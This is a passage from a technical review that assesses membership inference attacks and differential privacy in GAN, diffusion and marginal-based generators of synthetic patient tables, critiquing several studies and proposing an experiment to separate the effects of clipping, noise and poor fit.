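The same arithmetic casts doubt on another result. The true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate reached 72% against WGAN-GP and the diffusion model. That would require an AUC of at least 0.65, but the highest AUC for either model was below 0.57. Anyone who repeats the benchmark should check for ties before relying on these rates.

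There may also be leaks that none of the seven attacks could find. The MVN generator computes an average and a covariance matrix for each cancer type, then draws synthetic patients from the resulting normal distribution. Suppose a type has only two patients and the table has three genes. The two patients vary only along the line through them, so every synthetic patient falls on that line. Any other patient almost certainly doesn't, so an attacker needs only to check whether the target is on the line.

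The breast cancer cohort is a larger version of this example. Each MVN generator trained on 978 genes from about 875 patients, split over five subtypes. Every subtype had fewer patients than genes, so its synthetic rows fill only part of the 978-dimensional space, and all its training patients lie in that same part. The program adds a little noise in every direction for numerical reasons, which slightly blurs the boundary. The benchmark's attacker has the target's exact gene values and could probably still recognise most of the training patients.

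Öztürk and colleagues recommend MVN as a baseline because it is fast and produces very useful data, and they describe its privacy risk as moderate. A hospital should run this check before accepting that description. GANs don't have such a simple geometric flaw, but the example shows how much a score can depend on which attacks the testers thought of. In the gene-data challenge that Tucker and colleagues entered, changing the distance measure was also enough to find many more members.

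### Alzheimer's cohorts and generators that are not GANs

Winzell, Arvidsson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research*, tested two smaller tables, one with 18 columns for 2,430 people from the ADNI study and one with 23 columns for 4,492 people from the A4 trial. They ran two generators with DP, DataSynthesizer at ε from 5 to 200 and the diffusion model TableDiffusion at ε from 1 to 100. They ran CTGAN only without DP, so the study includes no private GAN. They also ran Synthpop, a non-private program that builds synthetic rows from decision trees, and DataSynthesizer without noise.

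The membership attack had a recall of about 0.65 against Synthpop in both cohorts. Its recall against DataSynthesizer without noise was below 0.5, which the researchers take as the level of guessing, but still clearly higher than against any of the remaining generators. Recall is the true positive rate, so it doesn't measure how many outsiders the attack wrongly identified as members. Without the false positive rate, 0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks. The distances between records also support the concern about Synthpop, because for about half of the real ADNI participants, the nearest synthetic person was closer than the nearest other real one.

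Noise reduced the measured leakage of DataSynthesizer, even at ε = 200. An ε that high gives no meaningful guarantee, so the reduction shows only how the program behaved against one attack. Even the lowest setting, ε = 5, gives DataSynthesizer a weak guarantee, because the general formula still allows an attacker's advantage of 0.987.

The researchers measured how useful the synthetic data was by training classifiers on it and testing them on data from real participants. One task was to predict which people have abnormal levels of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. The table gives the AUC of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on this task.

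| Training data | ε | ADNI | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.868 | 0.947 |
| Synthpop | none | 0.868 | 0.942 |
| DataSynthesizer | none | 0.860 | 0.944 |
| DataSynthesizer | 100 | 0.741 | 0.827 |
| DataSynthesizer | 5 | 0.513 | 0.717 |
| TableDiffusion | 100 | 0.750 | 0.505 |
| TableDiffusion | 1 | 0.544 | 0.521 |
| CTGAN | none | 0.764 | 0.880 |

At the values of ε that limit an attacker, predictions on ADNI were little better than guessing. The noise also distorted simple cohort statistics. In some private ADNI tables, the share of people with abnormal amyloid rose towards 100% because the synthetic measurements clustered around an average just above the cut-off.

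CTGAN scored well on most privacy measures in ADNI and was moderately useful. Winzell and colleagues think the dataset had too few people to train the neural networks sufficiently. If so, CTGAN's good privacy scores would again be a side effect of poor learning.

The researchers also tested a version of ADNI with 35 brain measurements instead of seven. Every generator's privacy scores improved, and the researchers suggest that adding columns could make specific records harder to identify. However, most of these scores depend on distances, which become less informative as a table gains columns. The extra measurements may therefore weaken the test while giving a real attacker more facts to match.

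### Non-private GANs that also score 0.5

Two other studies from 2026 attacked GANs trained without DP. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, trained CTGAN and a variational autoencoder on 20 columns of data for 5,831 people in rural Korea. The attack's AUC was between 0.496 and 0.502 for both generators and all four diseases. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found about 5% of the members, the same as guessing would.

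Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the synthetic rows to predict a disease, such as diabetes, and the attacker used that classifier's confidence about a real person to guess whether that person was in the generator's training data. Information about an individual could therefore reach the attacker only through the generator and then through a model that predicts one diagnosis. The classifiers also performed poorly. For diabetes, high cholesterol and high blood pressure, their AUCs on real patients ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, and the ones trained on the autoencoder's rows found none of the stroke patients. Classifiers that learned so little about the disease are unlikely to reveal much about who was in the training data. The researchers call this a shadow-model attack, but the attacker does not train generators with and without the target's record.

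The reported AUCs would also be compatible with 21 of the roughly 5,248 people in each training set being fully exposed, since that would raise the AUC only to 0.502.

Kim and colleagues measured the distance from each real person's record to the nearest synthetic row and reported the 99th percentile as the risk for the 1% of people most vulnerable to copying. But a larger distance means less risk of copying, so the 99th percentile describes the people least at risk. The near-copies would be at the first percentile.

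Masud and Hasan (2026), in *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling*, trained WGAN-GP and CTGAN on three public tables about stroke (5,110 people), diabetes (100,000) and cardiovascular disease (68,599). Attack AUCs were about 0.50 throughout, and they state that this verified that privacy was preserved.

All 500 rows that WGAN-GP, one of the generators Masud and Hasan attacked, produced for the stroke table broke at least one basic rule, such as that sex must have a valid code, body mass index must be plausible and children can't be married. CTGAN broke the rules in 45% of its stroke rows. Masud and Hasan then drew 16 candidates for each row and kept the one with the fewest violations. This removed all the violations, but a classifier trained on the result had an AUC of only 0.48 on real stroke patients, up from 0.38 before the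 selection but still below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The attacker also received only 500 rows from a diabetes generator trained on 70,000 people, so the test offers little guidance to a hospital that wants to publish a full-sized table. The distance check also conflicted with the attack results. After the selection step, all of CTGAN's cardiovascular rows lay within a chosen distance of a real person, compared with 22.6% in the stroke table. That may only be because a table with few columns and tens of thousands of people is crowded, and an attack that scores 0.50 on everything can't show whether this is the reason.

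Neither study shows that CTGAN is safe without DP. When Stadler and colleagues attacked outliers using shadow models, the same kind of generator almost completely exposed one Texas hospital patient. The two studies also do not show that DP is useless, because an attack can test DP only if it succeeds against the non-private version.

The table shows how close each study came to such a test. "No" means the researchers describe no such step. An ε counts as meaningful if it clearly limits an attacker.

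| Study and generator | Outlier targets | Shadow models | Non-private control | Meaningful ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: DPGAN | No | No | Yes, WGAN, but the F1 scores can't show whether the attack worked | No, 10,000 |
| Li and colleagues: EHR-M-GAN | No | No | The attack covered only the non-private version | 4, with a large δ and no attack |
| Öztürk and colleagues: DP-CTGAN | No | No | Yes, CTGAN, but the attack failed on it too | No, 50 |
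| Öztürk and colleagues: DP-CVAE, not a GAN | No | No | Yes, CVAE, and the attack succeeded on it | Yes, 4 |
| Winzell and colleagues: DataSynthesizer and TableDiffusion, not GANs | No | No | Yes for DataSynthesizer, with higher recall than the private versions | Only TableDiffusion at 1 |
| Kim and colleagues: CTGAN | No | No, despite the name | The attack covered only non-private models and failed | None |
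| Masud and Hasan: WGAN-GP and CTGAN | No | No | The attack covered only non-private models and failed | None |

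## What noise and clipping cost, and which of them protects

An attack on a differentially private GAN can fail for three reasons. Clipping may make a patient's contribution to the training too small to find, noise may hide it, or the generator may fit the table so badly that its synthetic rows reveal little about any patient.

For the patient with charges of $2 million, clipping cut his influence on each update to a fortieth, which can be enough to defeat an attacker who sees only the synthetic table. An attacker who could see the exact gradient sums would still find him, and a finite ε requires noise as well as clipping. A collapsed generator that gives every synthetic patient the same charges also hides him, but its table is useless, and a better training run later may expose him.

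### A fall in attack scores with no guarantee behind it

Hyeong, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Membership Inference Attack*, reported one of the few attacks that clearly worked on table GANs trained without DP. They trained CTGAN, two other GANs and a variational autoencoder on four tables, one describing 13,000 surgical patients. Their black-box attacker runs the closest-row attack on 100 synthetic rows. Their white-box attacker also searches the generator's latent codes for a closer match.

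They tested DP training only on CTGAN, and dropped its gradient penalty because it is hard to combine with DP. For a fair comparison, they also retrained the non-private version without the penalty. On the Adult census table of 32,000 records, the black-box attack reached an AUC of 0.77 against the non-private version, and the white-box attack reached 0.79. They then trained CTGAN with DP-SGD and with DPGAN, which clips the discriminator's weights instead of its gradients, at noise multipliers of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.5. They repeated each experiment more than 100 times.

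The two lower noise settings give no formal protection. At σ = 0.0001, a single update that includes a patient has μ = 10,000, which corresponds to an ε of about 50 million. Both attacks still scored lower than without DP, and the black-box AUC dropped below 0.5 for both training methods.

Noise that small cannot be the reason, but the quality of the synthetic data gives a hint about what was. DP-SGD made the data much worse, but the damage showed no trend as the noise grew 50,000-fold. If noise were the cause, the damage should have grown with it, so clipping or some other part of the DP-SGD program is the more likely cause. With DPGAN at low noise, the quality was sometimes close to that of the non-private model. The black-box attack failed there too, but the white-box attack still found members. A hospital that ran only the black-box attack would have missed this leak, and anyone who received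 the generator could have used it.

Leakage may not explain all of the 0.77 score. An AUC that stays below 0.5 over 100 repetitions means the non-members were closer to the synthetic rows than the members. A generator that has learned nothing about individuals shouldn't produce that pattern if both groups come from the same population. It is also surprising that 100 rows reveal so much about 32,000 people. Hyeong and colleagues don't describe how they chose the non-members. If the two groups already differed, the attack may have partly detected that difference.

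For the surgical patients, the white-box AUC stayed below 0.67 under DP and varied a lot between runs. The non-private baseline for comparison is unclear because the same four non-private scores appear under the figures for all four tables. One of them is an R² of 0.60 for predicting house prices, although a model trained on the real house sales reached only 0.421.

Hyeong and colleagues also found that better synthetic data went with more successful attacks. The correlation between the black-box attack's AUC and the score of a predictor trained on the synthetic rows was positive for all 16 combinations of generator and table, ranging from 0.65 to 0.998. They don't say what differed between the points behind each correlation. If it was the number of synthetic rows, the result is weak evidence about generators, because more rows help both the predictor and the attacker. But the same pattern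 appears when different generators are compared in the gene-data benchmark by Öztürk and colleagues. Where the pattern holds, anything that makes the synthetic data worse, even a bug, will lower the attack score. A lower score under DP is then evidence of protection only if the data stayed about as good.

### What clipping does on its own

The clearest tests of clipping without noise come from classifiers. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) reports that, for a classifier of shopping records, clipping at a norm of 10 with no noise lowered a membership inference attack's true positive rate from 14.37% to 3.86%, while the classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, the rate fell to 0.5%, although ε was still 62.5. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) reports that clipping alone also significantly weakened its attack on image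 classifiers, and that at the higher clipping norms a very small amount of noise reduced the attack to chance.

Clipping probably works because these attacks succeed mostly on records with large gradients, which it shortens. But it does not make a training run that includes a patient hard to tell from one that leaves him out. If only one patient has a certain diagnosis, some of the discriminator's weights depend mainly on him, and they still change when his gradient is clipped to length 1. An attacker who knows the other records could look for that change. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) shows that refining an attack can also offset some of clipping's protection. Clipping lowered the scores of all its attacks on a classifier, but the more refined ones still did better than the simple ones.

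Zuo and colleagues measured how clipping affects a GAN's synthetic data, but did not attack the clipped models. They trained CTGAN without DP on three tables and changed one component at a time. On Adult, clipping the discriminator's gradients lowered the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) of a classifier trained on the synthetic rows from 0.718 to 0.684. On a table of bank customers, clipping raised it from 0.648 to 0.707, and on the third table it made almost no difference. They clipped once per step instead of once per record, so the test may understate the harm from DP-SGD's clipping. Removing the gradient penalty did more harm than clipping on all three tables, and lowered balanced accuracy on Adult to 0.547. Clipping by itself therefore need not ruin a table GAN, and the damage in Hyeong and colleagues' DP-SGD runs may come from their settings.

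### Noise in the discriminator or in the generator

A developer can also choose whether to protect the discriminator or the generator. In *DTGAN*, Kunar, Birke and colleagues (2021) built a conditional Wasserstein GAN in both versions. One trains the discriminator with DP-SGD. The other follows GS-WGAN, which trains many discriminators on separate parts of the data and adds noise to the gradients that reach the generator. They compared both versions with PATE-GAN and DPGAN on tables of census records, credit card transactions and bank loans.

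They trained four kinds of classifier on the real rows and on the synthetic rows, and scored them on held-out real rows. The table gives the average drop in score from using synthetic rows, so smaller numbers are better. Average precision is a score that depends heavily on how well a classifier finds the rare class.

| Generator | AUC lost, ε = 1 | AUC lost, ε = 100 | Average precision lost, ε = 1 | Average precision lost, ε = 100 |
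|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTGAN, private discriminator | 0.302 | 0.265 | 0.483 | 0.475 |
| DTGAN, private generator | 0.377 | 0.387 | 0.604 | 0.565 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.246 | 0.416 | 0.576 | 0.566 |
| DPGAN | 0.408 | 0.373 | 0.580 | 0.592 |
| DTGAN without DP | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

The private discriminator beat the private generator on both measures. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to splitting the training data, which leaves each of the private generator's discriminators with few rows and updates. The private generator preserved the correlations between columns better at both values of ε. PATE-GAN had the smallest AUC loss at ε = 1, but Kunar and colleagues ran its original code, which has no teacher discriminators or privacy accountant.

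Relaxing ε from 1 to 100 recovered little of the loss, though ε = 100 guarantees almost no privacy. The privacy accounting may be part of the reason. Kunar and colleagues add noise to each record's gradient separately, then calculate each update's privacy loss as if one person's record had entered all 64 noisy gradients in the batch. It enters only one, so the calculated loss per update, before adjusting for random sampling, is at least 64 times too high. Their models therefore trained for fewer steps than the stated ε permits. However, they also leave the gradient penalty without noise, as *CTAB-GAN+* does, and no accounting covers that leak, which understates the privacy loss.

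They also ran a shadow-model attack on five target records per table. It guessed correctly 52% to 53% of the time against the version without DP, and 47% to 51% of the time against the private generators at ε = 1. The attack was too weak without DP to show much protection, whichever network had the noise, although they took the result as evidence of strong protection.

### The price of each epsilon

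That comparison uses the standard test of usefulness, called train on synthetic, test on real. Zuo and colleagues used it in their 2026 study of six financial tables of 1,000 to 150,000 records each. They trained their private versions of CTGAN and TVAE (a variational autoencoder for tables) at ε = 1, 5 and 10. They also trained both without noise, which isolates how much usefulness was lost to the other changes they made for privacy, such as replacing the bell curves with equal-width bins.

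The table averages the balanced accuracy over the six datasets. A classifier trained on real data scored 0.679, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Version | CTGAN | TVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, no DP | 0.620 | 0.646 |
| Private design, no noise | 0.637 | 0.601 |
| ε = 10 | 0.597 | 0.52 |
| ε = 5 | 0.597 | 0.50 |
| ε = 1 | 0.555 | 0.51 |

The TVAE figures at ε = 5 and 10 cover only five datasets, because on the sixth every synthetic customer belonged to the same class. For CTGAN, the redesign did not lower accuracy on average, so the noise accounts for the loss. At ε = 1, the noise removed more than half of the classifier's accuracy above chance. The loss also varied by dataset, with accuracy still at 0.681 on Adult at ε = 1 but near 0.5 on the table of 1,000 German borrowers even at ε = 10.

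Zuo and colleagues learned nothing about protection from the attack, because its success rate was between 41% and 55% for every generator, private or not. They report that the attacker's classifier most often gave the same answer for all the synthetic tables, which guarantees a success rate of 50%.

The attack probably could not detect the target that Zuo and colleagues chose, an arbitrary record given the wrong label, such as a good credit rating for a bad risk. Each value in such a record is common in its own column, and only the combination is unusual. The attacker's classifier received only the frequencies of values in single columns, where one more good rating among thousands doesn't show. Zuo and colleagues conclude that a low success rate is not a sign that the data is well protected, and they expect similar problems with medical tables.

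### Quality lost to the design

Some of the quality loss that studies attribute to privacy comes from how they train the GAN. Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*, noticed that DP-SGD adds noise only to the discriminator, which becomes too weak relative to the generator. The generator then learns to fool it with a few repeated outputs. They fix this by updating the discriminator many times for each generator update. This uses no extra privacy budget, because the number of noisy updates on real data stays the same.

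In tests on 60,000 images of handwritten digits at ε = 10, a classifier trained on the synthetic images recognised 40.3% of real digits when the GAN made one discriminator update per generator update. With 50 discriminator updates, it recognised 93.0%, against 97.0% for a GAN without DP. In runs with ten, the images were best at an ε of about 2.85, and further training used more of the privacy budget and made them worse. A larger ε therefore doesn't guarantee better data. Patient tables are much smaller and have more varied columns, so the gain may not carry over in full, and finding the best ratio on patient data also uses privacy budget.

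Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Tabular Generative Models*, trained CTGAN with and without DP on four tables, including one of 70,000 people with and without cardiovascular disease. On that table, DP lowered the usefulness score, which compares predictors trained on synthetic and real data, from 97 to 51 out of 100. It did not lower the membership risk score, which rose slightly, from 11 to 14, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect attack. DP did lower the risk of singling someone out by a unique combination of values, from 62 to 38, and the risk of attribute inference, from 24 to 2.

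The clipping method probably explains much of the loss. Zhu and colleagues clip the average gradient of the whole batch and add noise of size σC to that average. Ordinary DP-SGD divides the noise by the batch size, so with a batch of 500 and the same σ and C, their noise is 500 times as large.

They propose a diffusion model that preserves more quality. An autoencoder, trained with noise, turns each row into a short code, and the diffusion model learns to generate such codes. On the cardiovascular table, DP training of the autoencoder lowered the membership risk from 97 to 15, and the usefulness score only from 100 to 91. But the DP guarantee doesn't hold, because the diffusion model trains without noise on the codes of the real patients. Computing those codes uses the patient table again, so post-processing doesn't cover them. As in Hyeong and colleagues' experiments, the attack score fell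 a long way without a valid ε.

Padalko's (2026) University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Adaptive Differential Privacy Budgeting Strategy for Optimizing Synthetic Data Generation*, locates the bottleneck in the discriminator's design. It splits the discriminator of a private CTGAN into one path for sensitive columns and one for the others, each with its own noise. On Adult at ε = 1, this closed 79% of the gap in usefulness that the single-path version had left, and it beat the single-path version at ε = 5. Padalko argues that the generator inherits both guarantees without further privacy loss. But both paths use the same people's records, so two paths at ε = 1 each can add up to an ε of 2, and the comparison is fair only if the ε of 1 covers both.

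### Small cohorts and rare diagnoses

No design can avoid losing accuracy for very small groups, because a guarantee that keeps an attacker from finding one patient also limits what a doctor can learn about three. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Gaussian noise gives μ = 0.27 for one patient and at most 0.81 for three. If a clinic has either no patients with a rare disease or three, a researcher who studies the release can tell which is the case at most 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For ten patients the limit is 91%.

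Real generators lose much larger groups than that. In the Adult dataset, 23.9% of people have a high income. In the synthetic data from Zuo and colleagues' private TVAE, that share was only 3.09% at ε = 1, 0.04% at ε = 5 and zero at ε = 10. Their private CTGAN kept it between 18.7% and 19.6%. In the table of 1,000 borrowers, though, the same CTGAN turned a 30% class into 32.9% at ε = 1, 3.5% at ε = 5 and 19.0% at ε = 10. A clinic with 1,000 patients could get any of these shares by chance.

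They also tried balancing the classes by discarding records from the larger one before training. This restored the missing class in the private TVAE's output, but classifiers trained on its Adult rows still scored only about 0.52. The private CTGAN didn't improve consistently. In medical data, balancing also means the synthetic table no longer shows how common the disease is. It weakens the privacy guarantee too, because adding one patient with the disease lets one more patient without it into the training data. The stated ε, which covers one record, would have to cover two.

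Small cohorts also cause trouble before any noise is added. Hermsen and Mandal, in *Privacy and Utility Evaluation of Synthetic Tabular Data for Machine Learning*, found that CTGAN needs more than 1,000 rows of Adult to converge. They argue that attacks on generators trained on so few rows, including the attacks by Stadler and colleagues, are unreliable. This is a fair criticism of the generators' quality, but Stadler and colleagues' CTGAN exposed one Texas patient almost completely after training on 1,000 records. If that CTGAN had not converged, the result shows that a badly fitted generator can still leak, for example through the range of a column.

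Hermsen and Mandal also report that too much noise makes the training of a private CTGAN collapse at the start, while less noise only slows it. Researchers who test only one noise level can mistake such a collapse for the loss of quality that privacy normally causes.

### Discoveries that come from the noise

People who receive synthetic patient data often test whether two groups differ, for example whether men with high-risk prostate cancer have higher PSA levels (a blood marker) than other men. When no difference exists, such a test should report one at most 5% of the time. *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* examines whether this still holds for DP synthetic data. The researchers used data on 500 prostate cancer patients and 70,000 people from a cardiovascular dataset, as well as simulated data in which they knew whether a difference existed. They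 tested five generators, including a GAN that adds noise on the generator's side, and repeated every experiment 1,000 times.

Most of the generators produced far too many false discoveries, especially at ε of 1 or less. The GAN's error rates were very high and rose as privacy weakened. The researchers saved each GAN at successive values of ε during a single training run, so a larger ε also meant more training. The error rates may have risen because the GAN at first learned nothing about the two groups and later learned differences that were not in the data.

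The false discoveries arise because the noise distorts the generator once, and every synthetic row comes from that distorted generator. Suppose two groups of real patients have the same average PSA, but the noise shifts one group's synthetic average by a fifth of a standard deviation. With 25 synthetic patients per group, a test will usually miss the shift. With 500 per group, the p-value is about 0.002. Releasing more rows makes the false difference look more certain without adding any information about real patients.

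The same distortion can make synthetic data look better than real data. In some simulations, tests detected true differences more often in the synthetic rows than in the original rows, because the noise had created differences larger than the real ones.

Only one generator kept false discoveries at or below 5% at every ε. It smooths the counts in a histogram and draws a small sample from them. It needed about 20,000 original patients and an ε of at least 5 to find real differences reliably, so it can't help a small clinic. The researchers left it and the GAN out of the experiments on the 500 prostate patients because these methods need thousands of records. If a hospital knows in advance which test it wants, it does better to run a differentially private version of that test on the real patients' data, which beat every analysis of synthetic data in the study.

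### Counting instead of training

Several of these comparisons include generators that fit a statistical model to counts called marginals, such as the number of patients with each combination of sex and diabetes status. The noise added to these counts doesn't depend on the size of any network. If a hospital measures 20 two-column tables at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 17 patients. Noise of that size has little effect on a count of 300 but is larger than a count of ten.

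Liu, Wang and Cheng (2022), in *On the Utility Recovery Incapability*, compared DataSynthesizer, which uses PrivBayes, with two private GANs, raising ε from 0.1 to 4 in steps of 0.1. Classifiers trained on rows from DP-CTGAN stayed at about 50% accuracy on a two-class table of banknotes at every ε. PATE-CTGAN began to recover above ε = 3 on that table but failed on a table of Titanic passengers. DataSynthesizer performed best and improved steadily as ε rose.

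Their four tables have between 150 and 1,372 rows, and they did not test CTGAN without DP. Given Hermsen and Mandal's finding, a non-private CTGAN might not have converged on such small tables either, so the noise may not explain why DP-CTGAN stayed at 50%. The comparison also favours DataSynthesizer, which reads column ranges from the training table unless the user supplies them.

In the study of false discoveries, Private-PGM, another generator based on marginals, came close to the correct error rate with 20,000 patients at ε = 1, which the GAN never did. Most of those tests used only two columns, and Private-PGM measured every pair of columns in the table. In a hospital table with thousands of codes, it would have to leave out most pairs. In Öztürk and colleagues' gene data, a generator of this type lost the strong correlations between genes for this reason. For a table with a few dozen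 columns and a few thousand patients, a generator based on marginals is the safer starting point, and a GAN is worth using only if it does better.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

When ε is small and the code is correct, the privacy guarantee is enough to explain a failed attack. *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52 for attacks on two chosen records at ε = 1, using a neural generator that isn't a GAN. With Gaussian noise, an ε of 1 already limits the AUC to about 0.58. At ε = 10 the limit is 0.92, so the noise, the clipping and a poor fit are all possible explanations for a failed attack. Testing five versions of the same generator under the same attack would separate them.

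| Version | What a successful attack on it would show | Who has attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | The attack can find a leak | Hyeong and colleagues, with success; Kunar and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues, without |
| Clipping only | Clipping doesn't protect enough by itself | Hyeong and colleagues, nearly, at σ = 0.00001; the classifier studies |
| Noise only | Noise of this size doesn't hide an unclipped patient | None of these studies |
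| Clipping and noise | The ε is too large, or the code is faulty | All of these studies |
| No protection, but an equally poor fit | A poor fit doesn't prevent the leak | None of these studies |

All five versions need the same public column ranges, or a metadata leak will hide every other effect. They also need the same network, batch size, number of steps and targets, with the targets chosen beforehand. The noise-only version should add noise of the same absolute size, σC, as the version with both noise and clipping.

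The poorly fitted version is the hardest to build. A developer can stop the non-private training early, when its synthetic rows are as useful as those of the private model. But stopping early also gives each patient's record fewer chances to affect the weights, which by itself lowers leakage. Training a second version with a smaller network for the full number of steps would check for this effect. The versions should be matched on several measures of quality, since two generators can have equal classifier scores but differ in the rare diagnoses they generate.

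Suppose the attack's AUC for an outlier is 0.90 without protection, 0.60 with clipping only, 0.85 with noise only, 0.55 with both, and 0.85 for the poorly fitted model. Most of the reduction then comes from clipping, and poor fit explains little of it. If the attack's AUC were also 0.55 for the poorly fitted model, the experiment would give no reason to attribute the reduction to DP training.

With 200 generators per version, half of them trained with the target, the margin of error for the difference between two AUCs is about ±0.11. That is enough to distinguish an AUC of 0.90 from one of 0.60, but not 0.60 from 0.55. The experiment would take 1,000 training runs, or about six weeks on one graphics card at an hour per run. Distinguishing 0.60 from 0.55 would take about 10,000 runs.

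Even if clipping alone defeats the attack, a hospital should still add noise, despite the loss in data quality, because the result holds only for the attack it ran. The hospital should also withhold the four versions without a valid guarantee and all the attack scores, since no ε covers them.
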